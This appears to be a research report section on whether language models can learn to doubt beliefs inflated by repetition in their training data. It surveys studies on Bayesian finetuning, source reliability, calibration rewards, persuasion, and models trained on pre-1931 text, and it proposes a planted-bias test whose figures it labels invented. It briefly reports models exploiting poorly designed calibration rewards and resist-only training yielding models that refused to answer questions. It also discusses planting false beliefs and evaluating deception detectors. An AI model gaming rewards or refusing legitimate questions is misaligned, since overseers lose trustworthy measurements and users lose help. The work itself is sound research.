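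Self-reports can also become accurate without training on self-description. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) finetuned models on decisions that followed a hidden preference, and with enough training some began to describe that preference correctly. As they did, the preference moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that put information into words could apparently reach it. The setting was artificial and the preference was new, but if the explanation is right, a model could contain information about where a belief came from, and even use it, while still giving generic answers to direct questions.

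## Training experiments: whether doubt can be taught

Most of the experiments so far tested models as their developers released them. Further training might improve how a model handles a biased prior. The model in the earlier example holds a claim at odds of 19 to 1, then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is false. Training might teach it to update correctly, which would lower its confidence to 66%. It might also teach the model to give less weight to evidence from less reliable sources. Or it might teach the model to consider why it holds the claim so strongly, and to start with lower odds if the reason is that the claim was often repeated in its training data. Only the last of these would teach the model to doubt its prior. Researchers have taught models to update well and, to a small degree, to weigh sources by reliability, but they have hardly tried to teach this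 doubt.

### Learning to update from a Bayesian teacher

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user never states a preference but reveals which flight was best after each recommendation.

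Suppose a user chooses a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 ten-hour trip with two stops. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with 624 equally likely sets of preferences. It drops every set under which another flight would have been better, such as caring only about price, and uses the rest to make its next recommendation. This assistant is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were right 36% to 38% of the time, regardless of how many rounds they had seen, compared with 33% for guessing.

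Qiu and colleagues then finetuned these models on example conversations. In one version the assistant always recommended the right flight, and in the other it gave the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows the models' accuracy after five rounds, in percent, from the worst of the three models to the best. The models were not trained on the hotel and shopping tasks.

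| Task | Original models | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38 | 53–62 | 68–76 |
| Hotels | 36–41 | 48–56 | 59–66 |
| Web shopping | 43–59 | 61–66 | 69–73 |

The Bayesian assistant makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than an assistant that is always right, because its guesses show how to get from evidence to a recommendation. The assistant that is always right picks the perfect flight in the first round, before the user has revealed anything, so its answers don't show how to use evidence.

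The shopping result is the most impressive because the products were real and nobody could have written down an exact Bayesian solution. But the models are small and old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would gain as much.

When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the original models did well after one round and then failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' priors, since most people prefer cheaper flights. The Bayesian-trained models improved from round to round, but they beat the originals in only some model families. So the prior from pretraining was useful with real people. The training taught the models how to use evidence about a user, but it gave them no practice in judging whether their starting point was sound. Their teacher started from equal probabilities because the simulated users were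 equally common.

### Whether the trained model has beliefs it uses

A model could copy a teacher's recommendations without having anything like the beliefs behind them. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the models, mainly Gemma, that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant's choice 84% of the time, while the version trained on right answers did so 69% of the time.

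Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. The models might not use these estimates when answering, so the researchers tested this by overwriting them. They averaged the activations from conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for low prices, and blended this average into the model's activations during other conversations. They then scored whether the recommendation changed when the new estimate called for a change and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the other model scored 52%, which is about chance.

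Differences in belief explain only part of the gap between the two models. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the other 52%, which rose to 61% when the other model was given the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs. The rest of the gap seems to come from how each model turns a belief into a choice. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for the best recommendation, agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose by 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model and by 9 for the other, whose beliefs evidently contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't use.

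The edits worked only when they covered eight layers and more than 30 tokens, so the belief has no single location. The belief also concerned one person's taste and formed over a few messages. The experiments on planted beliefs suggest that a claim a model has absorbed from thousands of documents would be harder to edit.

### Trust that depends on the source

Models fit their trust to a source poorly unless someone trains them to. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the choice of a predictor whose accuracy r the prompt stated. When wrong, the predictor picked at random among the other three options. Its choice should therefore multiply the odds of that option against any other by

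r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

At 25% this equals 1, so the advice carries no information, and at 0% the predictor's choice is certainly wrong. Both models still moved substantially toward that choice in both cases. They also moved further for a predictor that was right 1% of the time than for one right 5% of the time.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when evidence came from a more reputable source or a controlled experiment, though their accuracy did not always rise as well. On arithmetic problems, a faulty worked explanation raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

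Both of these experiments put the source in the prompt. For a pretraining prior, it matters more whether a model can learn less from an unreliable document while training on it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed that it might. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

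The first stage trained the model on definitions of aliases and on questions and answers about the same aliases. Each definition opened with one of two tags, which were random strings with no prior meaning to the model. One tag marked definitions that always matched the answers. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. The other tag marked definitions that never matched, so the answers about an alias defined as Socrates might describe someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

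In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. Nothing in this text rewarded it for treating the tags differently. Yet when the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions with the reliable tag more closely than those with the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn, though nobody had designed the training to teach it.

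The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at 1 billion weights, grew with model size, and vanished when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. It remains unexplained why, when asked only who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

Two things limit how much this could help with popular errors. When a tag was right for 95% of aliases, the model absorbed the false definitions carrying that tag more than the true definitions from the unreliable source, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. Also, "reliable" in this experiment means useful for predicting other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could count as reliable in this sense, because so much other text agrees with them.

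The model also seems not to record where a belief came from. With the usual word order, probes could not recover from its activations which tag had introduced an alias, but they could when the alias came before the tag. If the result with the usual order is typical, a model may learn less from a bad source and still be unable to identify afterward which of its beliefs came from it.

### Source labels in pretraining

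Web pages are already labeled by their addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website at the top of every document for the first 90% of pretraining, then removed the labels for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained without the labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

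The labels also let users choose a kind of source. On a test of everyday knowledge, this model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Even an invented address such as factquizmaster.com helped. So the model had learned to associate some sites with better answers, which resembles the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed.

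But the user still has to supply the address. Even without one, the labeled model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 35.2% for the ordinary model. An ordinary model trained on more data reached 37.8%, so the gain looks more like general improvement than a special resistance to myths. Gao and colleagues also found that scrambled addresses worked, and concluded that the labels mainly show the model which documents belong together. As in the experiments with labeled equations, a model can't tell which group of writers is right just from knowing which writers belong together.

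Labels that describe quality have been less useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that neither the site's name nor the rest of the address worked as well alone as the full address, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from hints about the topic. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained with labels is less likely to treat a false claim as true when only poor sources repeat it.

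*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark on which models struggle to set aside untrustworthy documents, suggests that more capable models trained with source labels could learn this skill. One obstacle it identifies is that models seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training, so they get little practice comparing them.

Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sources made no difference to the beliefs they planted, which seems to conflict with implicit meta-learning. The agreement among their documents may explain part of this. They also found that stating the claim directly and consistently mattered more than making the documents realistic. Still, the model had already been through pretraining, where real institutions have a track record. If implicit meta-learning were strong on ordinary text, the model should already have had some preference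 for those institutions. The lack of any clear preference suggests that the effect is weak outside the artificial setting, or that it depends on a document's origin and not on the names the document mentions. Negation Neglect, the finding that models absorb claims from documents that label them false, supports the same conclusion.

### Doubt about repetition and age

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to flag beliefs it holds because its training data repeated them, or to hedge a claim according to where it learned it. In the closest work, a study of popularity called *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. When the models answered wrongly about films and songs, each tended to be more confident the more often Wikipedia mentioned its answer together with the film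 or song, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. The wrong answers about basketball players did not show this pattern.

They also report that models err toward popular names, but this depends on the subject. When ChatGPT named the wrong birthplace, its typical answer was a much better-known city than the right one. When it named the wrong director, its typical answer was more obscure than the right one, with Wikipedia pages in 5 languages compared with 21.

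Ni and colleagues then used these popularity figures to correct the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%, and confidence matched correctness better overall. But the correction probably favors answers that are repeated often. Right answers usually had even stronger links to the question than wrong ones, so the correction mostly lowers confidence in answers with few mentions. It catches a bad guess about an obscure film, but it would rate a misconception that thousands of documents repeat as one of the safest answers.

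Models don't seem to make this kind of correction on their own. In a multiple-choice test by Abdallah and colleagues, accuracy fell from 45% when models chose the least popular options to 3% when they chose the most popular, but their confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. The researchers deliberately chose popular answers as the incorrect options, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy.

Teaching a model to expect that the world has changed since its training should be easier, because the direction of the error is known. Attempts so far have changed only what year a model believes it is, and only partly. Finetuning on shifted dates mostly failed to change the year implied by OLMo 2's verbs, but training on newer text did change it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that between the two stages of pretraining, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024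 in the larger one. Newer text makes a model's knowledge more recent, but it doesn't teach the model to allow for the months after its training ends.

In published guidance, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to allow for the time that has passed since its knowledge ended. This is the right kind of doubt, but the instruction covers only dates and is given in the prompt.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

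Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding right answers and nothing else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state its confidence q in each answer, and paid it

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, saying "60%" earns 0.36 on average. Saying "100%" earns 0.20 and saying "0%" earns nothing. In general, an honest report of a probability p earns p² on average, so the model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and then being honest about it.

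With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the same calibrated "60%" would earn about −0.07 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero, so the reward would favor it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards, losing accuracy mainly on the harder questions. Some rewards that resist this still left models relatively overconfident, and others left them relatively underconfident.

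Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. After training with the ordinary reward, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 points. With their reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was about one point lower. On six unfamiliar tests, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 21 after training with theirs. The improvement therefore carried over, but the model remained far too confident and sometimes assigned incompatible answers confidences that totaled more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

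Unlike pretraining, this training rewards a model for learning which of its answers tend to be wrong. But the reward depends on an answer key. If the key contains a popular error, the model gets the highest reward by repeating that error with full confidence. And if the training questions rarely have a popular wrong answer, the model has little opportunity to learn that popular answers can be wrong.

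### Doubting too much, or only in words

A model trained to doubt might learn only to sound doubtful. Damani and colleagues have some evidence on this. They asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, which reduced the 37-point gap only to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even when it wrote no analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not from discussing uncertainty.

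A model's doubt can also be real but indiscriminate. Suppose a model holds 200 claims at 95% confidence. Of these, 160 are well founded, and 95% of them are true. The other 40 are overrated because of repetition, and only half are true. That makes 172 true claims, or 86%. If the model lowered its confidence in everything to 86%, it would be perfectly calibrated by the usual measure but would have identified none of the 40. The average squared penalty would fall from 0.129 to 0.120. It would fall to 0.088 if the model instead kept the 160 at 95% and lowered the 40 to 50%. Lowering confidence in only the overrated claims therefore reduces the penalty five times as much as lowering it in everything, but the model must have some way of telling which claims are overrated. If it has none, lowering its confidence in everything is the best it can do.

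The clearest experimental case of overcorrection involves persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models argue about trivia questions and recorded which replies led to right answers later in the conversation. They used these records to train some models only to resist wrong suggestions, some only to accept right ones, and some to do both. In half of the test conversations, the model's answer was right and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's answer was wrong and the other speaker argued for the right one. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the largest model, with 70 billion weights, ended up with the right answer.

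| Training of Llama 3.1 | Should keep its answer | Should change its answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training the model only to resist nearly destroyed its ability to accept a correction. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, apparently because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. A test containing only misinformation would have hidden these failures, because the resist-only model did best on a separate set of such conversations. It gave in 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the model with balanced training and 61% for the original.

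Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller model decided when to give way after balanced training, which penalizes both stubbornness and gullibility. They could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other speaker's. Adding whether the other speaker was right did not significantly improve the prediction. The model had learned to consult its prior more consistently, rather than to doubt it. This works on trivia, where the more probable answer is usually right, but when the prior favors a popular error, the same rule would make the model reject the correction and accept the error from anyone who suggested it.

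## Verification: what would show that a model doubts its prior

To test whether a model doubts the right beliefs, researchers need a list of beliefs that deserve doubt. If they write the list themselves, they may leave out errors they share with the model, because they learned much of what they believe from the same newspapers, textbooks and journals. The list can contain only errors that somebody has already noticed, and the model's training data may already describe those. Grading against the list would also penalize some good answers. In 1930, for example, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. A model that flagged their view as overconfident would have been right, but a geologist grading it would probably have recorded a false alarm.

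Researchers can test whether a model doubts its prior by planting a bias themselves, so that they know exactly which beliefs it affects. They can also use a model trained only on old text, whose errors people have since discovered.

### Models that stop at 1930

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation.

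On short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Its modern twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were about equally good at basic language and number tasks.

A modern model told to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute, because the tests with forecasting questions showed that instructions to ignore later knowledge work only partly. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found the same problem in economic forecasts. One of their prompts tells the model that today is May 15, 2005, gives it the latest growth and inflation figures, forbids it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the US interest rate a year later. They then moved the date of the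 forecast past the model's release and kept the figures and the 2002 limit the same. A model that obeyed the instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases, but none of the tested models did.

Later knowledge can still leak into a model trained on old text. A version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms, but modern documents with wrong dates can slip through, as can old books with new introductions or footnotes. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model, TypewriterLM, had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the archive had dated a long-running serial by the year it began.

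Luo and colleagues also tested several such models on historical events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of 719 events before its cutoff, and for none of 1,025 later ones. When they didn't require the year, it showed some knowledge of about nine of the later events (0.9%). The figures for later events are lower bounds on leakage, since a model may have read about an event without being able to recall it. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be hard to detect.

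Post-training is another source of leaks. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its replies, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The last two steps could have taught talkie which old opinions a modern model rejects, which would spoil a test of whether it can identify them by itself. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this risk by building every training reply from the words of a historical document.

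### Asking which beliefs will not last

Nobody appears to have asked talkie which of its beliefs later generations will reject. Researchers could test this by collecting claims that most writers accepted in 1930, including some that people still accept and some that they have abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) sorts statements in a way that would suit this test, by whether they are true today and whether a particular historical figure would have accepted them. For example, Charles Darwin would have accepted the false statement that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. After checking that talkie asserts each claim, the researchers would ask it which ones educated people will reject in a hundred years.

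A claim that people later abandoned may have fit the evidence available at the time. Astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930 and counted it as the ninth planet. "There are nine planets" is now false because they changed the definition of a planet in 2006, which a model could not have predicted by doubting its sources. By contrast, many books of the period asserted that children inherited "feeble-mindedness" as a single trait, although some geneticists had already attacked the evidence. Only claims of this second kind test whether a model can discount repetition. Historians would have to select them by judging the evidence available in 1930, so the test would still depend partly on human judgment.

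The model may also be too weak for the question. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, and points out that training on old text doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one part of that text from another. One of the best clues to which beliefs of 1930 would fail is which beliefs of 1850 had failed by 1930, and a model that mixes up the two periods can't use it.

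The modern twin would help researchers interpret a failure. Its training data presumably covers many of the abandoned beliefs, so if it can't identify them either, the questions are too hard for a model of this size. But the developers, who publish as talkie-lm, list the twin only as a base model, so researchers would first have to train it to converse in the same way as talkie.

A series of models with successive cutoffs could supply some of the answers without historians. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series. Ranke-4B has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could find claims that the later models stop asserting, then check whether the earlier models had flagged those claims as suspect.

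Retracted research provides more recent errors. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo 3 answering confidently based on a scientific claim that had since been invalidated. Because OLMo's training text is public, researchers could check whether it contained the correction. If it did, the model was trained on the information it needed to doubt the claim but didn't use it.

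### A test with a planted bias

The closest work to a planted-bias test is *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued a model's pretraining on text that repeated false versions of well-established facts. Repetition tended to replace the old belief with the false one rather than make the model generally uncertain. The experiment measured what the model believed afterward, but a test of doubt would also have to measure whether the model can tell which beliefs came from repetition.

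The following test is new to this report. Nobody has run it, and its figures are invented.

Researchers write 200 claims about events that happened after a model's training text ends, so that it has no earlier opinion about them. Sutradhar and Roger included a category like this in their collection of false facts, and paired every false fact with a true one. The researchers then continue the model's pretraining on documents that repeat all 200 claims equally often. For 100 of the claims, the documents draw on many independent sources. For the other 100, the inflated ones, every document copies a single source. In each half, 60 claims are true and 40 are false. (The researchers write the documents, so they can make independent sources agree on a falsehood.)

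Afterward, they ask the model which of the claims it holds more firmly than the evidence supports, and compute

discrimination = % of inflated claims flagged − % of other claims flagged.

| Model | Inflated claims flagged | Other claims flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags every false claim and no true one | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| The trained model | 70% | 20% | 50 |
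| A twin that never saw the inflated text | 65% | 20% | 45 |

A model that doubts everything flags all 200 claims and scores zero. A model that only recognizes falsehoods also scores zero, because the two halves contain the same number of false claims.

The model scores 50, but its twin scores 45. The twin is a copy of the same original model, trained on everything except the documents about the inflated claims, so it has no information about which claims those documents repeated. Most of the model's score must therefore come from differences in the claims themselves, perhaps because the inflated ones sound more like rumors. Only the remaining 5 points could reflect what the model learned about its own training. Even that difference may be luck, since with 100 claims in each half, chance typically moves each score by about 6 points.

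The researchers could improve the design by choosing at random which claims to inflate for one model, then inflating the other 100 for its twin. The wording would then favor neither model on average, and each would serve as a control for the other. Researchers can't assign real popular errors at random, and those errors differ from other claims in many ways besides how often people repeat them.

Existing experiments show why such controls are necessary. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined a test in which models had to predict how strongly their stored knowledge, or a contradicting statement in the prompt, influenced them internally. Llama 3 was right 46% of the time about its stored knowledge and 54% about the contradicting statement. A simple classifier given only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time.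 The models could therefore have done as well without any access to their own internal states.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) states that a model with privileged access to itself should describe itself better than another model that sees the same text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to models they had trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The training improved the models' predictions. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen on records of Llama's behavior, and Llama on records of Qwen's, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.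 Asking a model about AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, is a control of the same kind that takes less work.

### Whether the model believes the claims

The researchers need to confirm that a model believes the planted claims before they score its doubts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. A hungry dog that runs to the kitchen probably expects food there. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, so the same action can fit several combinations of goals and beliefs.

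Prompts also make it harder to tell whether a model doubts its prior. In that paper's experiments, when Gemini's instructions said it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk out of that belief. But when the instructions gave it a role in an implausible story, it nearly always dropped the role after the user told it to stop role-playing. Similarly, a model asked to be skeptical might come to doubt a claim or might only play a skeptic, and its first reply could be the same either way.

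The depth-of-belief tests of Slocum and colleagues could show which planted claims the model came to believe, which matters for scoring. Suppose the model came to believe only 60 of the 100 inflated claims and flagged exactly those 60. Its self-report would be perfectly accurate, but it would score only 60 out of 100. Atkinson and colleagues addressed this problem in their work on planted preferences by comparing a model's self-report with both the preferences they had tried to teach it and those its choices revealed.

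### Further checks

A model trained to flag suspect beliefs may learn to recognize them only in the subjects it practiced on, so researchers should also test it on new subjects. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions followed the models' accuracy on questions like those in training, but in other subjects they followed how consistently each model gave the same answer. Predictions based on consistency would fail badly on popular errors, which a model may repeat every time.

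Asking a model which of its beliefs are suspect also reveals that some are. To test whether it doubts them without being asked, researchers could assign an ordinary task, such as writing a briefing that relies on 20 of the claims, and let the model look up four of them. If ten of the 20 are inflated, a model that chose at random would look up two inflated claims on average. A model that consistently looked up three or four without any hint would be using some information about the claims, and comparing it with the twin would show whether that information went beyond their wording.

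A model can also express doubt without changing how it acts. Suppose one inflated claim is that a new glue holds 80 kilograms. A model that doubts this should leave a larger safety margin when it designs a shelf using the glue. But a large margin might reflect general caution, so researchers should compare it with the margin for a similar glue whose strength independent sources support. The goal is the same in both designs, so a difference in margins would more likely reflect a difference in belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that agents, which act as well as talk, may be better subjects for such tests than chat models.

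The model's reasoning should also change its confidence by the right amount. If a claim started at even odds and every copy of it comes from one source that is right 70% of the time, the model should end up about 70% confident, however many copies it has read. The Martingale Score could then help show whether further reasoning entrenches the model's initial confidence.

Internal measures can help detect a model that is only playing a skeptic. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 to speak as historical figures, and it took on their identities 98% of the time. They used a probe to score false claims that those figures would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The finetuning raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims against a challenge 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised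 the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. In the planted test, researchers would look for lower probe scores on the inflated claims than on the others.

Such a result would still need careful interpretation because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. The false historical claims scored 0.43 after finetuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. This may be because the claims are familiar from old books. A probe that responds to familiarity would give high scores to repeated claims even in a model that had learned to distrust them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a probe can generalize only if the network has some consistent internal sign of what the probe is meant to detect. A network may have such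 a sign for truth but not for doubt about a source.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's activations. All three had helped in earlier work to uncover behavior that researchers had planted by finetuning, but none helped the investigator predict how edits to a prompt would change behavior that nobody had planted. Planted behavior often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behavior is usually something already in the prompt. An internal measure that detects doubt about 100 planted claims might therefore miss doubt about errors from pretraining. Researchers could check this on talkie, because its errors came from ordinary text and many of them are now known.
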